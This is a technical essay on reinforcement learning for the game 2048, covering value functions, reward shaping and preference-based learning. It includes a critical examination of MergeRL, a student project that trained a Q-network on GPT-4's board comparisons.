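After 10 billion positions, Guei's n-tuple networks still averaged less than 240,000 points, so deep networks seem to learn more from each position. N-tuple networks make up for this because training them takes so little computation. Guei estimates that one can learn from more than a trillion positions, and training the 625,377-point program took 66 hours on one processor.

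### Why some learners do so much better

Removing the discount factor is not enough to make a plain DQN play as well as the strong programs. Most of those programs do not discount, but they differ from the DQN in other ways too. Li and Peng trained two small Q-networks without discounting for 1,000 games each, and both ended about 90% of their games with a 128-tile or a 256-tile. Guei's early networks did not discount either. Li and Peng suggest that their own networks may have needed more training. Those networks also made 30% of their moves at random, a heavy handicap in a game where one slide can ruin a position.

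Afterstates help, but far too little to explain the gap between 1,443 points and 309,208. In the best test, by Szubert and Jaśkowski, they gave a 2.5-fold advantage with the same groups of cells and the same number of games.

The learners differ far more in how much they trained. The plain DQN played 5,000 games, fewer than a million moves in total, while the 625,377-point program trained on 200 million games, most of them much longer. Stochastic MuZero's average score doubled with ten times as much training. Szubert and Jaśkowski's larger program learned to build 16384-tiles only after about 350,000 games, 70 times as many as Saligram and colleagues gave the plain DQN. None of these researchers trained a plain DQN for nearly that long, so it remains uncertain how good one could become.

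Li and Peng also tried a search that used no learning. It looked 20 moves ahead and judged boards by hand-written measures, such as the number of empty cells and whether the tiles were in order. It built a 2048-tile or larger in 29% of games, far more often than their Q-networks did after learning from the score for 1,000 games. Li and Peng suggested that human strategy may be close to the best possible. Szubert and Jaśkowski's program, which learned from the score for a million games, built such a tile in 97% of games without hand-written measures or deep search.

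### The reward for a move and the value of a position

The claim that the score lacks strategy is true of a single reward. On any board, sliding left and sliding right earn the same immediate points, so no formula applied to those points could distinguish the two moves.

The state value V(s) is a different quantity. Under best play and without discounting,

expected final score = points so far + V(s)

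If two players have the same score now, the one whose board has the higher V(s) will finish with more points on average. An open board and a large tile in the corner raise V(s) because they make further points more likely.

To rank positions from different moments fairly, a program must add the points scored so far to V(s). For example, suppose a slide merges two neighbouring 32s and changes nothing else. V(s) is at least 64 points higher before the slide than after it, because the player has yet to collect the points for the merge. This is true even though the merged board may look better, with its larger tile and extra empty cell.

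Correct judgements about which of two positions leads to a higher final score add nothing to what the score defines, since anyone who knew the true values could work out every such judgement. They may still help a learner, because the true values are so hard to find. A judge who already understands corners can point out a bad slide in the first game, while the programs above had to play many thousands of games to discover the damage.

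### When points are the wrong goal

High scores and good play are nearly the same thing in 2048, but a designer may want something other than points, such as a program that reliably reaches the 2048-tile. Szubert and Jaśkowski noticed that their program's average score kept rising after the share of games with a 2048-tile levelled off. Occasional 16384-tiles are worth more points than reaching the 2048-tile reliably, so the score gave the program no special incentive to be reliable.

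A cautious policy might always build a 2048-tile and finish with 25,000 points. A bolder policy might fail to build the tile in one game out of ten, scoring 5,000 points, and average 100,000 in the others. The bolder policy would have a higher average score, 90,500, but win less often. A designer who cares only about winning could give a reward of 1 for the 2048-tile and 0 for everything else. That reward would match the goal exactly, but it would be sparse.

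In the board game Go, maximizing points can conflict more sharply with winning. Two players compete for territory, and the one with more points wins, whether by half a point or by fifty. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero learn only from whether they win, regardless of the margin. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains that when the margin is the reward, a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of a narrow one.

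Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. Its average margin is 0.4 points. Another move wins by 40.5 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5, for an average of 4.8. A program that maximises the average margin chooses the second move and loses most of its games.

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested this by training a program to predict the margin on a 9×9 board. They stopped after it had played 1.4 million games against itself, the last 80,000 without producing a better network. The program was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than versions of SAI, a program trained on winning, that had played a similar number of games. A gap of that size implies about one win in 5,600 games.

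The program also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. In balanced positions, it several times played to enlarge its lead when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result. These mistakes fit the explanation about margins. But this was a single training run, and its schedule drew on those of programs trained to win, so some of the gap may come from poor tuning.

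A perfect Go player would face no conflict between maximizing its margin and winning. Go has no randomness, so a player who could guarantee the best possible margin would win whenever a win was possible. Real programs are unsure how the rest of the game will go, so they average over the possibilities, and the move with the best average margin may not be the one most likely to win. 2048 itself is random, so even a perfect player would sometimes have to choose between a higher average score and a better chance of a 2048-tile.

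A reward for winning also has drawbacks. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* notes that programs trained on it make poor moves once they are ahead and play badly in handicap games, where one side starts with an advantage. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that the program KataGo uses a compromise, maximising the chance of winning plus a bonus that grows with the winning margin but levels off. An extra point therefore matters in a close game, but an unlikely win by fifty points is worth little more than a win by thirty.

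Margins can also be a better signal than wins. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) tested two versions of a search program in Carcassonne, a board game in which players lay tiles to build cities and roads. Both used 400 simulations, but one valued the simulated games by who won and the other by the difference in points. The version that used points won 45 of 50 games when it moved first and 48 of 50 when it moved second, even though the point difference is a less exact measure of the goal, which is to win. Points probably worked better because a margin distinguishes a narrow loss from a heavy one, so a program can learn more from a few hundred simulations.

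### A goal that no reward can express

A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot represent every goal. Suppose a delivery robot meets people at two narrow points on its route. Its owner wants it to pass on the same side both times, but doesn't mind whether that is the left or the right.

If both consistent policies are optimal, left and right must tie for the highest Q-value at each meeting point. A robot that passes once on the left and once on the right then also takes an action with the highest Q-value every time, so its return is just as high. No choice of rewards can make both consistent policies optimal without making the mixture optimal too. The owner can solve the problem by recording the first choice in the state, because a reward can then penalise a switch.

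Keeping the largest tile in one corner of a 2048 board does not raise this problem. The player can choose any corner at the start, and afterwards the board shows which one it is.

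## How preferences between states become a training signal

Programs learned from comparisons of positions long before deep Q-networks. Tesauro (1989), in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, trained a small neural network to play backgammon using moves he had chosen himself. His previous network had learned from scores for the strength of individual moves. These are hard to collect because an expert has to score every legal move, including the many obviously bad ones, and experts seldom think in scores. Recording which move the expert picks is much easier. Each choice implies a comparison with every move the expert passed over, and a backgammon player often has about 20 legal moves.

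The new network took two positions as input, the results of two possible moves, and learned to output 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was. An ordinary network trained this way can produce inconsistent rankings, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, or rank a different position higher when the two inputs are swapped. Tesauro prevented this by building the network from two matching halves. Each half reduces one position to a single number, and the output depends on the difference between the two numbers. The network therefore learns a score for every position, written Φ(s), although the training data contain no scores.

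In the largest and hardest group of positions, the network picked Tesauro's move 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the older method, and it needed about 300 weights instead of 8,000. It won 64% of its games against a commercial program, up from 59%, and made fewer severe blunders.

David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2017), in *DeepChess*, trained a network on comparisons without using an expert. They paired a random position from a game White had won with one from a game White had lost, and the network learned to tell which was which. The position from the won game is better for White on average, though not in every pair. About 386,000 recorded games gave them 3.9 million positions and trillions of possible pairs.

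The network was right on 98% of the pairs in a validation test. This is suspiciously high, because a position soon after the opening often doesn't reveal the winner. The researchers took ten positions from each game and appear to have set aside single positions for the test rather than whole games, so the network may have recognised many of the games.

The matches are better evidence. David and colleagues put the network into Falcon, a grandmaster-level program, in place of an evaluation function with more than 100 hand-tuned parameters. Over 100 games, the new version scored 51.5 to the original's 48.5, even though its evaluation was four times slower. With four times as much thinking time, it won 63.5 to 36.5. Its search didn't need numerical scores for positions, because it kept the best positions found so far and compared each new one with them.

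All of DeepChess's comparisons came from wins and losses, so they were another way to learn from the result of the game and added no outside knowledge of strategy.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A person or AI model that compares states, the judge, will not always give the same answer. The usual assumption about such answers is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(Φ(A) − Φ(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

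Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1.10 gives 75%, and a difference of 2.20 gives 90%. If s⁺ is the state the judge preferred and s⁻ the other one, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ(Φ(s⁺) − Φ(s⁻))

The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the judge's answer a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. A step of gradient descent raises Φ(s⁺) and lowers Φ(s⁻) in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite answer, so the scores change most when the model gave the judge's answer a low probability.

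Suppose 20 judges compare three boards from the game 2048. Fifteen prefer A to B, 15 prefer B to C, and 18 prefer A to C. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set Φ(C) to 0. Odds of 15 to 5 require a difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which gives Φ(B) = 1.10 and Φ(A) = 2.20. The difference between A and C then implies odds of 9 to 1, which matches the 18 of 20 judges who prefer A to C. At these scores, the updates cancel. For A and B, 15 answers push the scores apart with a strength of 0.25 each, and five push them together with a strength of 0.75 each, for a total of 3.75 in each direction.

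Real answers rarely fit this exactly. If only 15 judges had preferred A to C, the best-fitting scores for neighbouring boards would differ by 0.76. Those scores would predict 68% for the two closer pairs and 82% for A against C, although the judges would have split 75% to 25% on all three.

The model learns the spacing between scores only from how often judges disagree. If all 20 prefer A to B, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, from 0.0067 at a difference of 5 to 0.000045 at 10, so no finite difference minimizes it. The spacing then depends on when training stops, or on any penalty the designer puts on large scores. The same happens with a single judge who always gives the same answer. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists an alternative loss, max(0, 1 − d), where d is the difference between the two scores. This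 loss is zero once d reaches 1, so the designer's choice of 1 sets the scale.

How much judges disagree depends on how hard the comparison is, which may have little to do with how much the two boards differ in value. Every judge will prefer a board with an empty cell to an otherwise identical board with a stray 2 there, even if the empty cell is worth only a few points. The same judges may split evenly over two complicated boards whose expected final scores differ by thousands. The fitted scores would then be far apart for the first pair and equal for the second.

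### When the order of states is not enough

If a player could choose the next state directly, the correct order would be enough. But in 2048 the game adds a random tile. Suppose a safe slide always leads to a middling board M, while a risky slide leads to a very good board G or a poor board P with equal probability. The judge correctly ranks G above M and M above P. The best slide still depends on the points each board will bring:

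| Points still to come from G, M and P | Average, risky slide | Average, safe slide | Better slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, 4,000 and 0 | 5,000 | 4,000 | Risky |
| 10,000, 6,000 and 0 | 5,000 | 6,000 | Safe |

For such cases, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues) uses *stochastic dominance*. When the order is complete, one move dominates another if, for every level, it is at least as likely to reach that level or better. The risky slide is more likely to reach G, but it has only a 50% chance of reaching M or better, compared with 100% for the safe slide. Neither dominates, so the order doesn't determine which slide is better.

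The Bradley–Terry model converts judges' preferences into numerical scores. If 75% of judges prefer G to M and 90% prefer M to P, the scores are 3.30 for G, 2.20 for M and 0 for P. The risky slide averages 1.65, less than M's 2.20, so the agent plays safe. That is the right choice in the second row of the table but not in the first.

In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) set the spacing between outcomes differently, for games whose outcomes a designer can rank but not easily score. Their agent's reward is the share of recent games with a worse outcome. This rule also chooses a spacing, since it makes the agent maximise its chance of getting a better outcome than a random recent game. They tested it on a small game with two chess kings, where the aim was to win quickly. The agent learned to play very well without anyone specifying how much a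 faster win was worth, while agents rewarded only for winning had trouble learning to finish quickly.

In 2048, the judge can instead compare afterstates, the boards after a slide but before the new tile appears. If two slides earn the same points, the one with the better afterstate is the better slide, so the order of the afterstates is again enough to choose between them. But the judge then has to average over the possible new tiles, which the learned scores would otherwise have done.

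### Φ as a reward

The simplest way to use Φ is to reward the agent with Φ(s) on every step. Suppose an agent is in a state with Φ = 5 and can either stay there or finish the game for 100 points. At γ = 0.99, staying forever gives a discounted return of 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, so the agent never finishes. Similarly, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for progress towards a goal, and learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

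No board can recur in 2048, because every new tile raises the total on the board. An agent rewarded this way might still give up points to spend more moves on boards that the judge prefers.

### Φ as a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward. Their alternative, *potential-based shaping*, pays the agent for the change in Φ:

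F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a game of T moves, the discounted sum of these payments is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The terms +γΦ(s₁), +γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each cancel the matching negative term in the next bracket, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets Φ to 0 for finished games, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy's return falls by the same amount. The same cancellation happens from any state, so the shaped Q-value of every action is Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, so subtracting it leaves their ranking unchanged.

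In the example above, finishing now gives a return of 100 − 5 = 95. Staying gives −0.05 per step, or −5 in total if the agent stays forever. Finishing is still better by 100, as it was without Φ. This requires Φ to be zero for finished games. If the designer kept a judge's scores for finished boards instead, the agent would have a reason to end the game on a board the judge scored highly.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the environment, a designer who adds a reward of any other form may change the best policy, unless the added reward only rescales the original one.

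The guarantee covers the best policy but not the speed of learning, and a textbook from the University of Queensland warns that shaping can lengthen training as well as shorten it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping changes. With shaping, the error in a Q-learning update is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Grouping the terms gives

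r + γ[Φ(s′) + max Q(s′,a′)] − [Φ(s) + Q(s,a)]

This is the ordinary error of a learner whose Q-values are higher by Φ. Shaping therefore has the same effect as raising every initial Q-value in state s by Φ(s) and then learning from the game's own rewards. A good Φ gives the agent a head start, and experience gradually corrects a bad one. Adding a positive constant to Φ changes none of the judge's preferences but makes the agent more optimistic at the start, as did the initial values of 320,000 that helped the n-tuple programs in the game 2048.

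### Preferences as an extra loss

A designer can also skip the separate Φ and train the Q-network on the comparisons directly, as MergeRL does. The network's own estimate of a state's value, V(s) = max Q(s,a), takes the place of Φ, and the total loss is

DQN loss + λ · (−log σ(V(s⁺) − V(s⁻)))

The weight λ sets how strongly the judge's preferences affect training. Unlike a potential, this loss continues to influence the learned values as long as λ is above 0, so the network converges to a compromise between the game score and the judge's preferences.

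Two states are enough to show the compromise. Suppose the DQN targets for A and B are exactly right and stay fixed, λ is 1, and the judge always prefers A. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

learned difference = true difference + λσ(−learned difference)

| True V(A) − V(B) | Is the judge right? | Learned V(A) − V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 3.05 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 0.64 |
| −0.3 | No | 0.16 |
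| −3 | No | −2.11 |

A judge that is wrong reverses the order of two states when the true difference in their values is small, but not when it is large. Even a correct judge distorts the values, more than doubling the smaller difference. This can do harm when the agent must average over random boards or weigh a position against immediate points. Bootstrapping then carries the altered values into the targets for earlier states.

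With λ = 1, the difference can shift by at most 1. In a game with values in the thousands of points, the judge would have almost no effect unless the designer raised λ or scaled down the rewards. Lowering λ to 0 during training would let the agent use the judge's advice early and correct the mistakes later, as long as the network has enough training left.

### A potential equal to the state value

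If Φ equals the true state value V, the agent no longer has to look far ahead. The expected shaped reward for action a is the average of

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which equals Q(s,a) − V(s). This quantity is the *advantage* of the action. It is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one, so the best move is the one with the highest expected immediate shaped reward.

Suppose a 2048 board is worth 10,000 points without discounting. Sliding up earns 32 points and leads to boards worth 9,968 on average, while sliding left earns 64 and leads to boards worth 9,700 on average. The expected shaped rewards are 0 for up and −236 for left. An agent that considered only the next shaped reward would choose correctly, even though sliding left immediately earns more points. It would need to average that reward over the possible new tiles, since one lucky tile can make a bad slide look good.

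This requires scores with the right scale as well as the right order. If a judge's scores were perfectly spaced but 100 times too small, the two shaped rewards would be 31.68 and 61, and the short-sighted agent would slide left. Errors in Φ also change the short-sighted agent's choice whenever they differ between the next boards by more than the action gap, which may be only 1% of a board's value. But because Φ is a potential, an agent that also learns from later rewards can still find the best slide.

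### What comparisons of actions, states and segments reveal

Wirth and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference, which differ in how much the judge has to foresee and how much the learner still has to work out.

| The judge compares | The judge has to estimate | The learner has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions in one state | The long-term result of each action | What to do in other states |
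| Two states | How well play can go from each state | Which actions lead to the better states |
| Two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) | How good the observed behaviour was | Which actions deserve the credit |

Comparisons between states show how distant parts of a game relate, which comparisons between actions in one state cannot do. But to choose actions using comparisons between states, the agent needs to know which state each action leads to. In 2048, it can compute the afterstate of every move.

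The question put to the judge also has to be clear. "Which board is better?" could mean which looks better now or which will lead to a better result. Wirth and colleagues note that short-term judgements of states do not show whether one visit to an excellent state is worth more than several visits to a fairly good one. Judgements of long-term value avoid this problem, but they require a judge who can predict how the game is likely to go.

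Whole trajectories are the easiest for a judge to compare, because the judge can see how things turned out, but comparing them brings back the credit assignment problem. If the trajectories start from different states, the judge may also prefer one for its better start rather than its better play. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle this in practice. The best-known Atari experiments with human judges used short segments of play. These contain fewer moves that could deserve the credit, but the judge can't see what happens afterwards.

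Fürnkranz and colleagues use annotated chess games to illustrate the difference between judging moves and judging positions. Annotators mark moves from "blunder" to "excellent", and mark positions by which side is better and by how much. An excellent move may still lead to a poor position if it was the only way to avoid an immediate loss, and a player who misses a checkmate with a bad move may still be well ahead. Position marks resemble state values, and move marks resemble advantages.

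### Advantages mistaken for rewards

Most methods assume that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with this assumption using a task in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. Two segments of two steps both earn −2, even if one moves towards the goal and the other away from it. The usual model predicts that a judge is equally likely to prefer either, but most people would presumably choose the one that moves towards the goal.

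Their alternative compares *regret*, the expected return lost through poor decisions. When actions have fixed results and there is no discounting, a segment's regret is

V(first state) − (rewards in the segment + V(last state))

The segment that heads towards the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4 because it wastes two steps and requires two more to get back.

If judges compare regret and a designer fits a "reward" to their answers, the fitted function estimates the advantage. Treating that estimate as a reward does little harm if it is exact, because the advantage is what the agent would receive from shaping with a potential equal to V. The best policies therefore stay the same, and even a one-step horizon is enough.

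With an inexact estimate, the agent may never finish the task or may end it too soon. Adding the same number to every step's reward does not change which of two equally long segments has the higher total, so the comparisons cannot determine that number. If the best action in each state gets 0.1 instead of 0, the agent can collect unlimited reward by looping, and if it gets −0.1, the agent has a reason to end the task early.

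Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences based on regret. In 1,080 runs, they compared an agent that used the learned function as a reward with one that always took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the researchers had correctly predicted the better agent in 73 of them. They based their predictions on whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the best policy finished the task. The problem shrank when they extended the segments past the end of the task with steps that had a reward of 0, because these steps give the learned function a fixed reference point.

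Q-learning also needed less experience when the reward was the learned advantage instead of the true reward. This fits the idea that a preference can carry long-term information in a single step. But the simulated judges knew the exact advantages, so the experiment did not test how well people estimate them.

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models such as ChatGPT. Training usually treats each reply as a complete task, which amounts to setting γ = 0 in a conversation with many turns. This would be short-sighted if people's preferences reflected only a reply's immediate reward, but it makes sense if they reflect the reply's advantage.

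### Combining rewards with preferences between actions

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, present an agent that learns from both kinds of signal. They call its preferences "state-wise", but the judge compares two actions in the same state and not two states. The agent has a policy π that gives each action a probability, and its loss for a comparison is

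−log σ(α[log π(a⁺|s) − log π(a⁻|s)])

where α is a positive setting. The loss makes the preferred action more likely, without a separate model of the reward. Khorasani and colleagues prove that if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with the optimal Q-values as scores, this loss leads to the same policy as soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions. The Q-values in this proof include that bonus.

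When the environment gives rewards, the agent learns Q-values from them and makes its own comparisons. It takes a stored state, compares the action it took there with the action from the most similar other state in its replay buffer, and labels the action with the higher Q-value as preferred. On six simulated control tasks, the agent generally matched or beat SAC and improved more smoothly. These preferences contain only what the agent had already learned from the rewards, so any gain must come from how it used that information.

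Khorasani and colleagues also tested the agent without rewards in a grid world, using simulated judges who compared trajectories. It beat methods that first learn a reward from the comparisons and came close to an agent with access to the true rewards. In the main test, each answer was the majority vote of 500 judges. Such a vote is almost free of noise, since a trajectory preferred by 60% of judges wins practically every time. But it removes the disagreement from which the Bradley–Terry model learns the spacing.

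### Preferences that form a cycle

Some preferences do not fit any score. Suppose a judge ranks three 2048 boards on three features and prefers whichever board is better on two of them:

| Board | Empty cells | Tidiness | Largest tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

The judge prefers board A to B, B to C, and C to A. No Φ can fit all three answers, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the boards equal scores, as if the judge had no preference. A majority vote among judges can produce the same cycle even if each judge is consistent.

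In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) keep the comparisons instead of reducing them to scores. In their *Markov decision contest*, a function M gives the strength of the preference between any two state–action pairs. To compare two policies, they draw a pair from each policy's long-run behaviour and average M over the draws. A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it on this average. If an agent could choose freely among the three boards above, and each preference were equally strong, it would have to spend a third of its time on each to be optimal.

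They prove that an optimal policy never needs to remember earlier states if the starting state doesn't affect the long-run averages. Finding an optimal policy is also no harder, in a broad sense, than in an ordinary reward problem. With 10 states and 4 actions there are about a million deterministic policies, but a linear program with 51 variables finds a solution. They also give an iterative method whose error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

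Colaço Carr and colleagues tested a deep-learning version on 13 simulated control tasks that lasted up to 2,048 steps. They conclude that it learned significantly more efficiently than an earlier preference method. On 12 tasks, its results were either better or had confidence intervals that overlapped with the earlier method's, but an overlap does not show an advantage on that task. In 11 tasks, the preferences came from an ordinary reward, and the preferences had cycles in only two.

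Gathering comparisons can reduce an agent's performance when they also affect what happens next. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study an agent that compares two options at every state, such as a website that shows a user two items and records which one the user clicks. They score each option on its chance of beating a random alternative, which allows preferences to form cycles. If the pair shown also influences the next state, a comparison that teaches the agent something may lead to worse states for the rest of the episode. Over many episodes, the unavoidable loss is then multiplied by roughly the cube root of the episode's length, which is 10 for 1,000 steps.

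If the only goal is a high score in 2048, a strict cycle of preferences must contain a mistake, because states can be ranked by expected final score. Fitting a single Φ then loses nothing useful and may average out some of the judges' errors. Keeping the cycle makes sense only if the designer wants to satisfy the judges regardless of the score.

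## A 2048 Q-network trained on a language model's preferences

MergeRL trains a Q-network for 2048 on the points it scores and on judgements by OpenAI's language model GPT-4 about which of two boards is better. Three students at Stanford University built it in 2025 as a course project. It scored slightly higher than their plain DQN, but some of their figures are doubtful given the game's scoring rules.

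### How MergeRL trains

The network receives the logarithms of the sixteen cells, passes them through two convolutional layers with 2×2 filters, and outputs a Q-value for each slide. The discount factor is 0.99. Exploration starts at ε = 1 and falls to 0.05 over the first 10,000 games. The replay buffer holds 50,000 transitions, or about 250 games of 200 moves.

MergeRL adds three components to this DQN. One is a version of prioritised replay in which a transition's priority is

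size of the TD error + 0.3 × variance of several Q-networks' predictions

The variance is high where the networks disagree, which suggests that the agent has seen few similar boards. But the error is in points and the variance is in squared points, so their relative size depends on the scale of the rewards. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance is 400 and the second term is 120, six times a 20-point error.

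Another component produces pairs of boards for GPT-4 to compare. The agent plays two separate continuations from one starting board, with little exploration in what the students call the fast phase and a few random moves added to each in the slow phase. The students lengthen the fast phase as training goes on, so GPT-4 compares simple early boards first and more advanced ones later. GPT-4 chooses the board it considers more likely to lead to a high tile and long-term success. The students collected 100 pairs every 1,000 training steps and discarded unclear answers. At that rate, 50,000 games of 200 moves would require a million answers.

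The last component adds a Bradley–Terry loss, computed from these answers and weighted by λ = 0.1, to the DQN loss. The students call this direct preference optimization, after a method for training language models, but that method adjusts the probabilities of a model's answers, not a network's values.

### The case for asking GPT-4

The students argue that the points for a merge do not reflect how much space is left, whether the large tiles are in order or which merges are coming up. A DQN therefore learns to play greedily and loses when the board fills. GPT-4 can identify a promising board before it has earned any points, so its answers give the network frequent information about long-term prospects. It also costs less than a human expert and can keep evaluating new boards as the agent improves.

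The success of the n-tuple programs implies that a program can learn the strategy from the score alone. If so, much of this argument still holds, but the benefit would be faster learning.

### Results that do not fit the scoring rules

The first three columns of the table give the students' results. The last column shows how many points standard rules allow in games of 70, 200 and 215 moves, assuming the usual share of 4-tiles.

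| Agent | Average points | Average moves | Possible points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2,000–2,200 | 65–75 | At most about 800 |
| DQN with prioritised replay | 1,700–1,800 | 190–210 | About 1,650 to 2,700 |
| MergeRL | 2,100–2,300 | 200–230 | About 1,800 to 2,900 |

The plain DQN's row is impossible under standard scoring. Two starting tiles and 70 new ones add up to about 158. The highest-scoring board with that total holds a 128, a 16, an 8, a 4 and a 2. Building those tiles entirely from 2s earns 836 points, but some new tiles are 4s, which lowers the score by about 29, to roughly 807.

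A few very long games could not have raised the average enough. The DQN's figures imply about 30 points per move, while a player who builds a 2048-tile averages about 20. A game averages 30 only if it reaches roughly a 32768-tile.

The size of MergeRL's improvement depends on which of the DQN's figures is wrong. If the reported score is right, MergeRL gained about 100 points, or 5%. If the game length is right, the DQN scored at most 800 points and MergeRL nearly tripled that. But 800 points would be worse than random play, which averaged 1,100 points in a test reported in *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The students may also have counted rewards or moves differently in the DQN's run, in which case its row can't be compared with the others.

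The students concluded that prioritised replay made the agent survive longer but score fewer points, because it played safely instead of merging aggressively. The standard rules don't allow this trade-off, because with ordinary luck a game of 190 moves earns at least 1,500 points and a game of 75 moves earns at most 900.

The figures in the prioritised replay row are barely possible. To score only 1,650 points in 200 moves, the agent would have to finish with a board almost entirely of 16s and 32s. Any 200-move game with a 256-tile scores at least 2,200. The figures would make sense if the students also counted slides that moved no tiles, but the plain DQN would then have earned its points in even fewer real moves.

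MergeRL's own results are plausible, but they don't show that GPT-4 helped. MergeRL differs from the prioritised-replay agent in two ways, the preferences and the use of disagreement between networks, and the students did not test either one alone. They trained the plain DQN for up to 100,000 games and MergeRL for only 50,000, which may have lowered MergeRL's scores. They also don't report how much scores varied between training runs, so a gain of 100 points could be due to chance.

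The students also saw MergeRL keep large tiles in a corner, arrange rows in order and postpone some merges, while the plain DQN merged whatever it could. Such habits can develop without a judge, as when Horizon-DQN kept to two neighbouring directions. It averaged more than twice MergeRL's points after a tenth as many games. The students mention 512-tiles and 1024-tiles, but a 1024-tile requires at least 8,192 points, so an agent that averages 2,300 can build one in at most 28% of its games.

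### From a preferred board to a better slide

The preference loss needs one value for each board, but the network outputs four, and the students do not explain how they combined them. The obvious choice is the highest output, which is the network's estimate of the state value, but then each answer from GPT-4 changes only that output for each board. Suppose the outputs for the rejected board are 500 for sliding up and 499 for sliding left. Lowering the 500 by more than one point gives left the highest output, even though GPT-4 did not compare the two slides.

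Averaging the four outputs would avoid this, because the loss would push all four in the same direction. The students' listed algorithm instead subtracts one board's outputs from the other's. If their code does this literally, it compares sliding left on one board with sliding left on the other, and those two moves may have nothing in common.

Whichever version they used, GPT-4's answer doesn't directly show which slide to make on either board. It can improve play only through bootstrapping, which raises the target for the move that led to the preferred board.

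#### Two descriptions of the pairs

The listed algorithm also creates the pairs differently from the description in the text. It plays from the starting board to a board A, makes some random moves from A to reach a board B, and asks GPT-4 to compare A with this continuation of A, instead of comparing two separate continuations.

This makes the comparison much less useful. On average, the best play from A earns at least as many further points as random moves followed by the best play from B. Without discounting, the correct answer for the network is therefore always A on average, whatever the tiles look like. But GPT-4 had to judge which board would lead to a higher tile, and B has a head start because it already contains more merged tiles. GPT-4 could therefore reasonably prefer B and teach the network that B has more points left to earn.

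Comparing two continuations of equal length largely avoids this problem, because their tiles add up to nearly the same total. The agent may still have collected more points in one than in the other, and a judge may again prefer the board with more merged tiles, even if it leads to fewer points from then on.

#### The size of the preference loss

GPT-4's answers can hardly change the network's values when the preference loss has a weight of 0.1. The squared error's gradient with respect to a prediction is twice the error in size, or 106 for an error of 53 points. The weighted preference loss's gradient is never larger than 0.1, however wrong the network's ranking is.

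If the network trains on two boards equally often through both losses, GPT-4's preferences can change the difference between their values by at most the weight, 0.1 points. Even the smallest merge earns 4 points. The listed algorithm adds the two losses without a weight, which would raise the limit to 1 point.

A useful correction would have to be much larger. At γ = 0.99, a move that adds a 1% chance of losing within ten moves lowers the expected return by about 18 points. If the network wrongly values the riskier board 18 points higher, the preference loss could reverse the order only if its weight were above 36. Dividing every reward by 360 and keeping the weight at 0.1 would have the same effect.

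The students describe rescaling the board's tiles but not the rewards. GPT-4's answers could have more influence on boards that the replay buffer no longer contains, because no score error counteracts them there. Even there, their effect on training drops below 1% of its maximum once the network values the preferred board 5 points above the other. Unless the code rescaled the rewards, most of MergeRL's gain over the prioritised-replay agent probably came from something other than GPT-4.

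### Whether GPT-4 could judge a board

A larger weight helps only if the judge is good, and the students did not measure how often GPT-4 chose the better board. How well language models play 2048 is a rough indication of how well they judge boards. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026, *lmgame-Bench*) and Park, Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026, *ProAct*) tested newer models. In all three studies, the model chose every move itself.

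| Player | *lmgame-Bench* | *Orak* | *ProAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1,050 | 1,100 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1,630 | 1,120 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,570 | 1,060 | – |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | – | – | 167 |
| GPT-5 | – | 2,040 | 4,040 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | – | – | 4,663 |
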